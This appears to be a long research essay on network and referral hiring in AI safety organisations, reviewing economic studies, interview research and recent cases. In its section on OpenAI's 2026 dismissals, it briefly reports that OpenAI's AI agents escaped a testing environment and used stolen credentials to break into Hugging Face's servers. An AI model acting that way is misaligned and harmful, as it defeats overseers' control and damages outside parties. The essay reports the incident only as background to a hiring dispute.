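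Each referred worker did one task with their own recommender and another with someone else's recommender. About 34% of pairs of strangers submitted matching slogans. Working with one's own recommender raised that share by 37 percentage points, after adjustment for the partners' characteristics. The share of pairs that submitted matching slogans and met both requirements rose from 14% to roughly 25%. Pairs who knew each other also communicated more and enjoyed the task more.

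When paired with strangers, however, referred workers were no more likely than non-referred workers to produce a matching slogan. The improvement depended on the particular pair, so an employer would lose it by putting the new recruit on another team. Strangers who work together also get to know each other, and these tasks were too short to show how quickly, so in a permanent job the advantage might last a few weeks or several years.

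The recommender may benefit too. Pieper and colleagues followed 265 employees of an American call centre who had recommended someone the company then hired. While the two worked there at the same time, the recommender performed better and was less likely to quit. Pieper and colleagues think that having a friend at work makes the job more enjoyable. This was not an experiment, so the results could partly reflect when people choose to recommend their friends, for example when they are happy at the company.

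### Pay and length of service

Brown and colleagues studied an unusually long record from a financial company, covering 1,774 employees hired between 2000 and 2011, from support staff to senior management. About 29% were referred. Referred employees started on salaries about 2% higher than comparable non-referred employees. By the third year the difference had disappeared, and from the fifth year the non-referred employees earned more.

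Economists have a theory that explains most of this. A firm knows less about a stranger than about someone its staff have recommended. The stranger accepts a lower starting salary because they may turn out better than expected and earn more later. Strangers who are a poor match tend to leave, and those who stay are increasingly people the firm knows to be good, so their pay catches up with that of referred hires. On this theory, a recommendation gives the employer early information that it would eventually get by watching the person work.

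The theory doesn't explain why non-referred employees later moved ahead. Brown and colleagues suggest that referred staff may have stayed for less money because they valued working with people they knew. They acknowledge that favouritism is also possible, since a firm that hired weaker people as a favour would eventually find out.

Brown and colleagues found no sign that referred staff were better at their jobs in the long run. Referred employees were 92% as likely as others to be promoted over any given period, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were about 84% as likely to leave, a result close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. This gap did not shrink over time, though it did in a German study in Hoffman's review. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that neither the pay figures nor the departures establish that referrals caused the differences, because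 referred employees may have differed from the others in ways the company never recorded.

It is unclear how far the retention benefit extends to skilled professionals. At this company it was largest for support staff and shrank at higher levels. A 1983 American study found the opposite. People with college degrees stayed longer in jobs they had found through personal contacts, but those with a high-school education or less did not.

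The source of the referral may matter more than the level of the job. In *The Heterogeneous Impact of Referrals on Labor Market Outcomes*, Lester, Rivers and Topa (2021) used an American survey that asked people in many occupations how they had found their current jobs. Those referred by friends or relatives started on lower pay than non-referred workers and stayed longer, while those referred by business contacts started on higher pay and left sooner, apparently because they kept hearing about other jobs.

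A recommendation from a former collaborator in AI safety looks more like one from a business contact, though the two people may well be friends too. If the survey pattern holds there, the recommendations that are most informative about a candidate's work may also bring in the people other employers can most easily recruit. Lester and colleagues warn that the higher pay doesn't prove better matches, because people with many business contacts may just be able to bargain for more.

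The closest occupational comparison is a 1992 study by Simon and Warner, described by Brown and colleagues, that used a 1972 survey of American scientists and engineers. Those who had found their jobs through referrals reported higher starting pay, slower pay growth and longer stays. They answered from memory, and the study did not measure the quality of their research.

### What recommenders gain from a hire

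In an experiment by Beaman and Magruder (2012), cited by Pallais and Sands, employees recommended better performers when they knew that their own pay would depend on how the recommended person did. They could evidently identify better candidates than the ones they would otherwise have recommended. This result fits the model by Câmara and colleagues, in which recommenders are more honest when they have something to lose from a bad recommendation.

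Paying for the referral itself can have the opposite effect. In *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) persuaded a grocery chain to introduce referral programmes at random. According to their 2018 draft, they divided 238 stores into groups that received information about referrals or bonuses of different sizes. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality.

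Even then, the programmes produced only a modest number of referrals, yet they cut staff turnover by about 15%. In a 2019 draft, Friebel and colleagues also estimated that they reduced labour costs by up to almost 3%. Referred workers stayed longer than others, but most of the fall in turnover came from non-referred staff staying longer in stores with a programme. Turnover fell even in those stores where nobody had made a referral. The best-supported explanation was that employees liked having a say in hiring.

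Of these studies, the grocery experiment comes closest to testing a hiring policy, because it compares whole workplaces with and without a referral programme. The programme's main benefit did not depend on hiring anyone's friends. If the explanation for that benefit is right, an employer could get some of it by asking staff to help assess candidates from an open hiring round.

When the chain extended the programme to the whole company, referrals remained rare for grocery jobs but became common for other jobs, which Friebel and colleagues say people found more attractive. AI safety jobs are attractive enough to draw hundreds of applicants, so employers are unlikely to need bonuses to get recommendations. They will have more trouble finding out which recommenders are selective.

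### What carries over to AI safety

Better retention is the most consistently supported benefit of referrals, but its value depends on how many people would otherwise leave. An organisation with eight staff that normally lost 15% of them a year, an illustrative figure, would have 1.2 departures a year. If every employee had come through a referral, and referrals reduced departures by 16% as at the financial company, it would avoid about one departure every five years. That is useful when senior staff are scarce, but a call centre that lost most of its workforce each year would gain much more. The field also loses less than the employer when a researcher moves to another safety organisation.

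There is also fairly good evidence that a recommendation can improve the match between a person and a job, at least at the start. Pallais and Sands think their experiments may understate this effect, because their recommenders knew almost nothing about the job and had little reason to care about a long-term relationship with the firm. A safety researcher recommending a former collaborator knows what the work involves and will probably deal with the employer again. Such a recommender may be able to say that a candidate is unsuited to that job but good at another, which nobody in the oDesk experiments could do.

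These findings are hard to apply to AI safety mainly because the work is different. Most of the productivity evidence concerns tasks with quick, visible results, such as answering a day's questions or driving without an accident. In these jobs, a recommender has many chances to see whether a friend is diligent, and the employer soon finds out whether the recommender was right. AI safety work such as choosing a research problem or advising a government may not produce a clear result for years. None of the studies measures mission alignment, discretion or research judgment.

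The company studies also don't show what happens when an employer stops considering strangers. All of these firms also recruited through other channels. At the financial company, 71% of the people hired had not been referred, and referred candidates had to compete with them. An employer that simply hires someone suggested by a few friends removes that competition, so its recruits may be less able than the referred workers in these studies.

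This leaves open whether network hiring saves more than it loses through bad appointments, as Siobhan Ball calculated. The studies give no reason to think that referred workers are generally worse, which weakens the recruiter's claim that network hiring leads to many more bad appointments. But they don't count bad appointments, and Ball needs a comparison between employers that hold open rounds and employers that don't.

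### The records the field would need

AI safety organisations could start by recording how they recruited each new employee, including whether any recommendation came from a former supervisor or a friend. They would also need the scores from any interview or work test. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the recommendation provided information that the scores didn't, or whether the employer had accepted lower scores from people it already knew.

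Rating the person's work after one, two and three years would be more useful than rating it once at the end of probation, because the financial company's pay records suggest that early differences can disappear. Where possible, the rater should not know how the person was hired. In a small organisation, the supervisor may also have recommended the person, and would then be judging their own prediction.

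No single organisation could answer the question with its own staff. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individuals' ratings are spread. For a difference of a third of a standard deviation, n is about 141, so the study would need some 280 hires. That is about a quarter of the 1,100 full-time staff whom Stephen McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. The 59 fellows in the MATS comparison, even if they had divided equally, would have been enough to detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Employers would have to pool their records for several years.

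Pooled records would still omit the people employers turned down. Fellowships could address this better because they admit many people at once and observe them for months. A programme could hide the referees' names and letters from reviewers for a random half of its applications, then compare the performance of fellows chosen with and without them. It could also fill a few places by lottery among applicants near the cut-off, and follow the careers of those who narrowly missed out. If fellows chosen without references did just as well, employers would have less reason to reserve jobs for people their colleagues know.

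## Can a network tell who is committed, discreet and of good judgment?

AI safety employers most want a colleague's opinion of a candidate's mission alignment, discretion and judgment, and the studies of referred workers measured none of these. A colleague sees more of a candidate than an interviewer does, but can easily mistake familiarity with the field for commitment, loyalty to an employer for discretion, and shared opinions for good judgment.

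### Commitment and vocabulary

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* gives three reasons why employers want senior operations and strategy staff who already know and care about AI safety. First, these staff make decisions about priorities and sometimes stand in for the leaders. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary charity, and its managers need to understand why. Second, people work better and are happier when they believe in their organisation's mission. Third, learning the field takes time, and busy staff are reluctant to teach it.

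These reasons cover two qualities, mission alignment (believing in the work) and context (which takes time to teach). Someone standing in for a leader needs both. An employer can teach context but can't easily make somebody care about the work.

An interview is a poor test of commitment, since any candidate can claim to be committed. A colleague may have watched the candidate turn down a better-paid job, or abandon a favourite project once it stopped looking useful. This is good evidence because the candidate gave something up. People outside the network can make such sacrifices too. In their second study, Linnik and Ismaili spoke to at least three people who had left stable, well-paid positions to try to get into AI safety while supporting families. But nobody in the field had seen them do it and could vouch for them.

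Employers often ask about candidates' involvement in the field's community rather than their commitment. Five people on the hiring side of that study independently described values questions that depended on which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined and how fluently they used the field's vocabulary. Somebody who went to several conferences because their friends were going could pass such questions, while a civil servant who has worried about AI for years could fail them.

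Linnik and Ismaili had already suspected in their first study that hiring managers mistake a lack of context for a lack of alignment. Committed newcomers may not know how the field expects them to express commitment, while people who know the language may only be pretending to be committed. One employer who commented on the research wanted candidates to understand that AI might cause human extinction and might develop very fast, but didn't mind whether they knew the phrase "takeoff speed", the field's term for how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The employer also thought that the field had hired a bit too much from its own circle.

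Suppose an employer interviews 200 people, half of them from inside the field's network, and 80% of each group are committed to the problem. The employer asks a vocabulary question that 90% of the insiders and 30% of the outsiders pass, whether or not they are committed. Of the 120 people who pass, 96 are committed. The employer has turned away 64 committed people, and the share of committed candidates is still 80%.

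Now suppose that 90% of insiders are committed but only 70% of outsiders are. Then 85% of those who pass are committed, compared with 80% of the original pool. The question helps a little, but only because it picks out insiders. Of the 80 people it excludes, 58 are committed.

### Alignment first or competence first

The participants in Linnik and Ismaili's first study disagreed about how much weight to give alignment. Some treated it as the foundation for everything else. They were willing to hire someone who cared a great deal but knew little, because they thought a committed person could learn the context on the job, while an employer would struggle to fix a lack of commitment.

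Others put professional competence first. They argued that applicants largely select themselves, because anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and limited career visibility has already shown some commitment. They thought strict questions about values mostly drive away strong candidates. The two groups could easily reach opposite decisions about the same person. One candidate in the second study had begun presenting the same experience differently depending on which approach an organisation seemed to favour. Nobody has systematically tested which approach produces better staff.

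The self-selection argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. An experienced manager who takes a large pay cut to join a small non-profit gives stronger evidence of commitment than a graduate who joins a leading AI company and may be taking the best-paid job on offer. 80,000 Hours says that salaries at AI safety organisations have risen and are often good by non-profit standards, so taking a job at one is weaker evidence of commitment than it used to be. Applying is even weaker evidence, because AI can now write the application.

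For operations posts, participants on both sides of the argument relied mainly on work tests, so they could hire without settling it. A work test can show that a candidate can build a budget, but not whether they would cut the right programme if the money ran out.

Some employers also look for cultural fit, which Linnik and Ismaili distinguish from alignment and context. AI safety organisations often expect people to explain their reasoning in unusual detail, ignore professional conventions and compare everything by cost-effectiveness. A candidate may care deeply about the risks and still dislike working this way. An employer can reasonably want to know that before hiring, but shouldn't treat it as evidence that the candidate doesn't care.

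### Promotion into strategic roles

The best argument for strict screening is that junior hires may later be promoted into jobs where a lack of commitment could do a lot of harm, even if it did none in their first job. According to 80,000 Hours, many organisations have trained and promoted junior employees into senior positions because they couldn't find experienced outsiders who understood their thinking. An events assistant may be running a programme three years later and helping to decide the organisation's purpose.

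A commenter on Linnik and Ismaili's research, who had run a small field-building organisation, said an employer can either hire someone without much commitment and severely limit how far they can rise, or require reasonable alignment and a grasp of strategy from the start. The first option creates an awkward relationship with a capable employee. The commenter thought it might work for an accountant who was happy to remain an accountant. But another organisation might later hire the accountant for a role that needed more commitment, so the original employer would have imposed a risk on the rest of the field.

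The commenter, who admitted having little management experience, doubted several participants' claim that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, and suspected that people who said so had low standards. But one organisation in the study had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. This person picked up the context within weeks and, by the organisation's account, made it much more efficient.

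The promotion argument justifies asking more of a future programme director than of a payroll manager. 80,000 Hours accepts that well-defined jobs, such as building an IT system, usually require less knowledge and motivation. These requirements also vary between organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a detailed worldview that affects all its work, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, has fewer shared views for new staff to accept.

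But the argument concerns decisions an employee will make years later, and people's commitments change in that time. Some grow more worried about AI once they work on it, and others lose interest or change their minds. An employer that promotes from within can watch how a person behaves for several years before giving them strategic responsibility. This provides far better evidence than a referee can offer at the outset, but it helps only if the employer is willing to pass over somebody whose work is otherwise good.

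### Discretion towards whom?

Many jobs in the field involve secrets. Staff at AI companies know how unreleased models work and where their security is weak. Outside evaluators see confidential material from several competing companies, and policy staff hear things from officials that could end careers if repeated. An organisation can lose its access after a single leak, so employers want to know before they hire someone whether that person will keep quiet.

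An interviewer can do little more than ask what a candidate would do in a hypothetical case, and most people know the right answer. A former colleague may have seen how the candidate handled a real one. But when someone keeps a secret, there is usually nothing to see. Suppose a colleague knows of 20 sensitive matters that a candidate dealt with, and none leaked. Someone who leaks one secret in eight would still have about a 7% chance of keeping all 20 (0.875^20 ≈ 0.07), so the clean record can't rule out such a person. There may also have been leaks that the colleague never heard about.

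Informal references are also a problem because they involve sharing private information. A referee who talks freely about a former colleague's mistakes is useful to the employer but may be showing poor discretion.

Even a referee with perfect knowledge would have to decide whose secrets matter. Employees owe their employer some confidentiality, but safety staff may also feel obligations to outside evaluators, colleagues at other companies and the public. These obligations usually coincide, but they conflicted at OpenAI in autumn 2026.

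OpenAI said on 1 October that its investigation had confirmed that three employees handled sensitive information outside established procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

Two of them had helped investigate a serious incident. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over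 AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had given the way he did it as the reason for his dismissal, without further details.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They said that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, nobody at the company would know what was allowed. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring, and they wrote that he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

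In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three fired employees alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI repeatedly denied this. It replied to the letter that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work depended on a high degree of trust. The company did not explain publicly what each person had done.

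Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either one casts doubt on the idea that a network can vouch for discretion. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. People with such records can get excellent references from across the field. If OpenAI is right, people whom the network trusted broke their employer's rules. If the researchers are right, they were careful with secrets and lost their jobs for talking to people outside the company in ways that helped make AI safer. A referee at METR and a manager at OpenAI might honestly disagree about whether any of them was discreet.

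OpenAI's position also has a safety argument. A company will share more with outside investigators if it can control what information they disclose, and a few unauthorised disclosures might persuade it to admit fewer investigators. The researchers answer that people who see a risk first need to be able to discuss it with outside experts, and that well-defined procedures would let them do so without fear. Both sides seem to agree that clear rules are important, but disagree about whether OpenAI had them.

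Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, had a similar dispute with OpenAI, which dismissed him in 2024 for alleged leaking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's side in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that the company protected its secrets poorly against foreign spies. After a security incident, he shared the memo with the board and received a formal warning for doing so. The company questioned him about his team's loyalty before dismissing him. He says the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive.

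Shortly afterwards, current and former AI company employees published an open letter about the general problem, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, but they wanted anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and protection for staff who went public after those channels had failed. An employer that asks a referee only whether a candidate "can be trusted" won't learn whether the candidate would use such a channel, or how the referee would feel about it.

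### Judgment when results are slow

Research and policy decisions in AI safety may take years to produce a clear result, and some never produce one. If a policy adviser persuades a government to drop a proposed rule, nobody can see what the rule would have done. 80,000 Hours notes that organisations in this field often work on neglected problems with few feedback loops, so staff can't simply try things and learn from the results.

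Employers therefore value judgment highly and have trouble finding evidence of it. Researchers can at least show their papers, but managers, as 80,000 Hours observes, can't easily demonstrate good judgment, and people outside the field have few opportunities to practise making strategic decisions about AI safety. This is why recruiters often turn to trusted referrals and people they meet at conferences.

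A former colleague has heard the candidate's reasons as well as their conclusions. Some of the work also produces results quickly. An experiment may fail within a week, and a forecast about next year's AI models can be checked next year.

On the larger questions, though, the colleague has no results to go by and must rely on their own view of what the right decision was. Simple arithmetic shows how little they can learn this way. Suppose an employer is right about 70% of difficult yes-or-no questions. One candidate is right about 80% of them and another about 60%, and all three make their mistakes independently. The employer agrees with a candidate when both are right or both are wrong:

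Stronger candidate: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

Weaker candidate: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

The stronger candidate agrees with the employer only slightly more often, 62% of the time compared with 54%. The employer would need to observe about 300 decisions to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If the employer were right only half the time, the two candidates would agree with it equally often, so it could not use agreement to tell which was stronger.

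A third candidate who shares all the employer's opinions, including the mistaken ones, is right on 70% of questions. The employer will judge this person the wisest of the three, although the stronger candidate has better judgment. Two people who have read the same essays and discussed them with the same friends may well agree about this often.

In some jobs, agreement with the employer is part of the work. A chief of staff, who makes decisions on behalf of a chief executive, needs to know how that executive would handle a situation. 80,000 Hours quotes one expert who would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on "strategic taste". One of the expert's examples was drawing up a budget on the assumption that very powerful AI will arrive soon. A candidate who doubted that assumption would draw up a different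 budget, and the leaders might conclude that the candidate lacked taste, even though they would especially need to hear those doubts if they were wrong.

Employers don't always explain what they mean by judgment. A talent-matching specialist in Linnik and Ismaili's second study had received requests to screen candidates for taste, judgment and a "unique online presence", none of which had a shared definition. Without one, the specialist can only look for people who resemble those the employer already admires.

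### Hiring as cultural matching

The sociologist Lauren Rivera examined how this happens in other professions. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), she interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite American investment banks, law firms and management consultancies, 40 from each industry. She also spent nine months in the recruiting department of one such firm, where she helped run events, talked to interviewers about the candidates they had just met and sat in on discussions of whom to hire.

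More than half of the evaluators ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion in job interviews. By fit they usually meant similarity in leisure interests, background and manner. They looked for candidates they would enjoy spending long hours with, and got excited about those who shared a sport or a taste in travel. Similarity also affected how they judged merit, because they tended to see the experiences that had led to their own success as signs of ability. Rivera concluded that these concerns often mattered more to evaluators than productivity alone.

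Rivera did not follow the recruits to see how they performed, so the study can't show that the firms chose badly. The candidates had already passed a selection that strongly favoured graduates of prestigious universities, and several may have been equally able to do the work. Fit also matters more to the job in AI safety than at a bank. Enthusiasm for rowing doesn't help anyone value a company, but concern about AI risk could affect what a safety researcher chooses to study.

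Rivera's evaluators felt that they were identifying good colleagues, and many could give reasons. The evidence is most useful as a warning that this feeling can mislead. An AI safety director who enjoys an hour's conversation with a candidate about the likely course of AI will feel the same whether the candidate has excellent judgment or just reads the same websites.

Most of Rivera's evaluators were also interviewing strangers. Interviewers can favour similar strangers as easily as similar friends, so an AI safety organisation that advertised every post and then held unstructured interviews could end up with much the same staff as one that hired through its network. Networks probably make the problem worse, because a referee who liked the candidate for being similar passes them to an employer who likes them for the same reason. The employer then mistakes this shared preference for two independent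 assessments.

### The founding of Mechanize

Acquaintance may not be a reliable guide to mission alignment, since people whom the field knows well sometimes go on to do things that their former colleagues consider harmful. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced a company called Mechanize. All three had worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had helped to found. Epoch AI is a research non-profit that studies trends in AI and had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Mechanize would build simulated workplaces and other material for training AI systems, with the eventual aim of automating all work in the economy.

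Many people concerned about AI risk were dismayed. They wanted more time to make AI safe before it became more capable, and three respected researchers were now trying to make it more capable sooner. Some critics also complained that donors worried about AI risk had paid for the expertise the company would now use.

The founders denied that they had betrayed anything. Besiroglu replied that automating labour could produce vast abundance and much higher standards of living. In a later essay, *The future of AI is already written* (2025), the three argued that economic incentives make full automation inevitable, so people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to bring it about. In their view, delay would deny people great benefits without preventing the outcome critics feared. Someone could hold this view and still care a great deal about how AI turns out.

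The future founders of Mechanize had not hidden their opinions either. Barnett had argued publicly in 2023 against an indefinite pause in AI development. A month before Mechanize appeared, Epoch itself published an article in which Erdil and Barnett argued that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work. The case therefore differs from that of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder deceived many people in effective altruism who trusted him.

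One case can't show how often networks misjudge people, especially one that became well known because it surprised so many. Epoch also needed researchers who could analyse trends accurately, whether or not they wanted AI to slow down, and it may have hired exactly the people it was looking for. If anyone was mistaken, it was those who assumed that a person with a good reputation in the field must share its usual conclusions. A referee could truthfully have described any of the three as thoughtful, well informed and seriously interested in the future of AI without telling an employer whether that person wanted to hasten that future or delay it.

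## Which capable people does network hiring miss?

Critics of network hiring worry most about false negatives, meaning suitable candidates whom an employer rejects or never considers. These mistakes are harder to notice than bad hires, which an employer usually discovers sooner or later. An employer could use its application files to check what became of rejected applicants a few years later, but it has no record of people who never heard about the job.

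Managers therefore get lopsided feedback. They have to deal with a bad appointment, perhaps for months, but nobody blames them for overlooking a stranger. Even a staff shortage can be hard to see. Zurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that if an organisation can't find a new leader, one of its researchers may take over out of duty, so outsiders see no gap. A participant in Linnik and Ismaili's first study described people without an operations background running operations, making decisions as researchers would, and producing work that needed correcting. The organisation knew about these problems but couldn't know whether an experienced manager elsewhere would have taken the job.

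Turning away capable people does not always harm the field. According to one comment in *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines*, an employer with 300 to 500 applicants can take the best one and leave many who are about as good. Only one applicant can get the job, whichever hiring method the employer uses. Network hiring harms the field only if the employer picks someone worse than a person it overlooked, or leaves a job empty while a suitable person is looking for work.

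### How referrals affect people who never get one

The economists Lukas Bolte, Nicole Immorlica and Matthew Jackson modelled this kind of loss in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (*Journal of Labor Economics*, 2026). In their model, each employer has one retiring worker, who refers one candidate to replace them. The employer sees exactly how good the candidate is and decides whether to make an offer. If it doesn't hire the candidate, it can draw one person at random from an open pool, without knowing how good that person is. The limit of one draw represents the time it takes to find and assess strangers.

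The pool contains people nobody referred and people employers met through a referral and turned down. Employers turn down the weaker candidates, so the average quality of the pool falls below that of the whole population. Economists call this a lemons effect, after the slang for a bad used car. It also makes employers more willing to accept a referred candidate, because hiring from the pool has become less attractive.

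Suppose 100 people want jobs and 50 of them are suitable. Forty employers each receive a referral for a different person, and the 40 people referred are typical of the whole group, so 20 of them are suitable. The employers hire those 20 and reject the other 20, who join the 60 people without a referral, of whom 30 are suitable. In the remaining pool of 80, the suitable share has fallen from 50% to 37.5%. The people without a referral are as able as before, but employers can't tell them apart from the people other employers have rejected.

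Now suppose that the 40 retiring workers mostly know the same people, so their referrals go to only 20 candidates, two referrals each. Ten of the 20 are suitable, so employers find 10 suitable people through referrals instead of 20. The 10 unsuitable candidates join the 80 people without a referral, 40 of whom are suitable, so 44% of the pool is suitable. Concentrating the referrals weakens the pool effect because employers vet and reject fewer people.

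The table follows all 40 employers until each has hired someone, with averages for those who draw from the pool.

| | No referrals | 40 referrals to 40 people | 40 referrals to 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people hired through referrals | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Suitable share of the open pool | 50% | 37.5% | 44% |
| Suitable people hired from the pool | 20 | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| Suitable people among all 40 hires | 20 | 27.5 | 23.3 |
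| Chance of a job for a suitable person without a referral | 40% | 25% | 33% |

Referrals help these employers in both cases, which supports the efficiency argument, but employers do better when the referrals reach more people. The better pool doesn't make up for leaving 10 suitable people unvetted. Bolte and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for two groups whose members refer only within their own group. The closer each group's share of the jobs is to its share of the population, the more the workforce produces.

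In the model, a second referral for the same person helps that person bargain for higher pay but gives employers no new information. But in AI safety, a second opinion can correct a mistaken first one. Even so, employers who ask the same well-known researchers for names will probably hear some names repeatedly and others never.

The example also shows how employers could underrate strangers. When 40 people receive referrals, everyone hired through a referral is suitable, but only 37.5% of those hired from the pool are. A manager who looked only at the staff would conclude that people with contacts are more capable, although the two groups started out equally able. Bolte and colleagues warn that anyone who judges a group by its employed members can make this mistake.

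### Is it a bad sign to be unknown?

An older model, from Montgomery's *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (1991), is less favourable to people without contacts. Casella and Hanaki describe and adapt it in *Information channels in labor markets. On the resilience of referral hiring* (2005). In the model, half of the workers are productive, but employers can't tell which ones in advance. Productive workers are more likely to know other productive workers, so a firm with a good employee asks that employee to recommend someone. As a result, the people left on the open market are less able on average.

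In Montgomery's model, having no referral is evidence of lower ability. In Bolte and colleagues' newer model, people without referrals are as able as everyone else and are at a disadvantage only because they share a pool with rejected candidates. Everybody finds work in Montgomery's model, so referrals change who earns what but not how much the economy produces. Bolte and colleagues allow for unemployment, so an employer can fill a job with a weak candidate while a better one has no work.

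Each model fits some candidates in AI safety. If someone has worked in the field for five years and no colleague will recommend them, an employer has reason to wonder why. But a hospital manager or civil servant who lacks a referral because they have never met anyone in the field may be just as capable as someone who has one. An employer who treats every missing referral the same way will underrate these newcomers.

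Casella and Hanaki asked whether people outside a network could get around it by paying for a certificate of ability, for example by sitting an exam. In their model, employers kept hiring through the network under most conditions, even though certificates usually carried better information. Unless an exam is extremely accurate, it has to be expensive to deter weak candidates, but an expensive exam lets firms hire more cheaply through the network. This result depends on wages adjusting, which they do less freely at a non-profit with set salaries, but it suggests that a good new credential wouldn't automatically displace personal recommendations.

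### Eighteen experienced professionals

Linnik and Ismaili's second study shows what candidates without contacts can run into. Its 18 professionals had worked for about 15 years on average, and some for more than 30, in areas such as technology, law, government, healthcare and communications. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships and conferences.

Many capable candidates could not work out what employers wanted. Nine said they didn't know which signs of ability mattered. One person with roughly 15 years of experience in digital products found that organisations couldn't think of any use for those skills. Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning how to assess the work, and five people complained of job descriptions that combined several jobs. Others faced questions about community events and vocabulary, which test familiarity more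 than commitment.

The selection process itself could be exhausting. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests and a work trial, for a job managing a small team. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, but the final interviewer didn't know about that work. Seven of the 18 came to feel that continuing was unsustainable. Five had started their own projects, and three were considering it.

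Network hiring did not cause all of this. The candidate who went through eight stages was in a formal process, and an employer that tests people badly will lose good strangers however widely it advertises. But contacts make the same process easier. A well-connected applicant can ask a friend what the organisation really wants, and may hear of jobs that it never advertises. The field is also so small that employers are kept from learning about their mistakes. One interviewee held back criticism of an organisation that had served as a reference and was close to other possible employers.

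How Linnik and Ismaili recruited interviewees probably made entering the field look harder than it is. Most came forward after reading the pair's first article, which argued that the field was hard to enter and asked for people's stories. People who had entered easily had less reason to reply, although those who had given up earlier were also unlikely to see the article. The pair didn't separate interviewees who had found work from those still looking, and nobody tested whether the 18 could do the jobs they wanted. The figure of seven out of 18 therefore can't be used to estimate how many capable people the field loses. The interviews are better evidence of the kinds of obstacles people face.

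### Senior operations staff

The strongest case that network hiring misses capable people concerns senior operations staff, who run an organisation's finances, hiring and administration. Zurek argues that leaving such a post empty can stop an organisation from growing, since a good head of operations might allow it to hire several more researchers. Zurek's impression from anecdotes is that employers want someone both experienced and committed, but mostly find committed juniors and experienced people who lack commitment.

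In summer 2026 a field-builder set out to match experienced operations people with employers, and described the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. In July the field-builder made an initial check of 27 searches for senior operations staff across the field. Only seven had succeeded in the previous six months, though employers filled a few more posts over the following month. Many searches had lasted at least four months and drawn hundreds of applicants. About half of the successful searches were closed rounds.

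The field-builder was also tracking about 200 current vacancies of all kinds, of which only about 110 were fully open to the public. Figures for unadvertised hiring in AI safety are rare, but this one comes from one person's list, and someone who spends the summer asking employers about hidden vacancies will find more of them than a job board does.

After about 100 conversations, some 40 of them with people who had more than ten years' experience, the field-builder dropped an initial assumption that there were hardly any suitable people. Many senior people were worried about AI, had taken several courses and understood the risks well. Most of the career changers had discovered the subject within the past six months. Employers had rejected some of them at the first stage without explanation and others at the last stage for poor cultural fit.

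These were impressions from conversations with people who had mostly chosen to take part. Few of the field-builder's 60 or so recommendations had led to an offer yet, though the earliest were only two weeks old. But several of the candidates had won offers, or come close, without the field-builder's help, at organisations including Coefficient Giving and BlueDot. So some employers, using their own tests, found good people in the group that others had been turning away.

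A few hiring managers told the field-builder they were wary of senior people from outside effective altruism and the rationalist community, because they had worked with one or two who turned out badly. The field-builder thought this unfair, since nobody stops hiring students after meeting a bad one. The managers may also have made the mistake Bolte and colleagues describe. If colleagues could tell them about the insiders they were considering but not the outsiders, the outsiders they hired would disappoint them more often, even if the two groups were equally able.

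One commenter suggested instead that young founders who have never managed anyone may not want to give a senior employee the authority the job requires. They might reject one candidate after another for cultural fit, or hire somebody unlikely to challenge them. If so, these employers would leave the post empty however many good candidates they met.

Employers also struggle to explain what they are looking for. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, described the problem in a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026). Advertising for a "senior" person deters talented young people, advertising for a "highly skilled generalist" mainly tests self-confidence, and requiring experience of the same work excludes people who could learn it. Trusted acquaintances know what West means by "highly skilled", so asking them for names works well,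 West wrote, "but means I don't hire from outside my circle".

### Former officials, organisers and people far from the hubs

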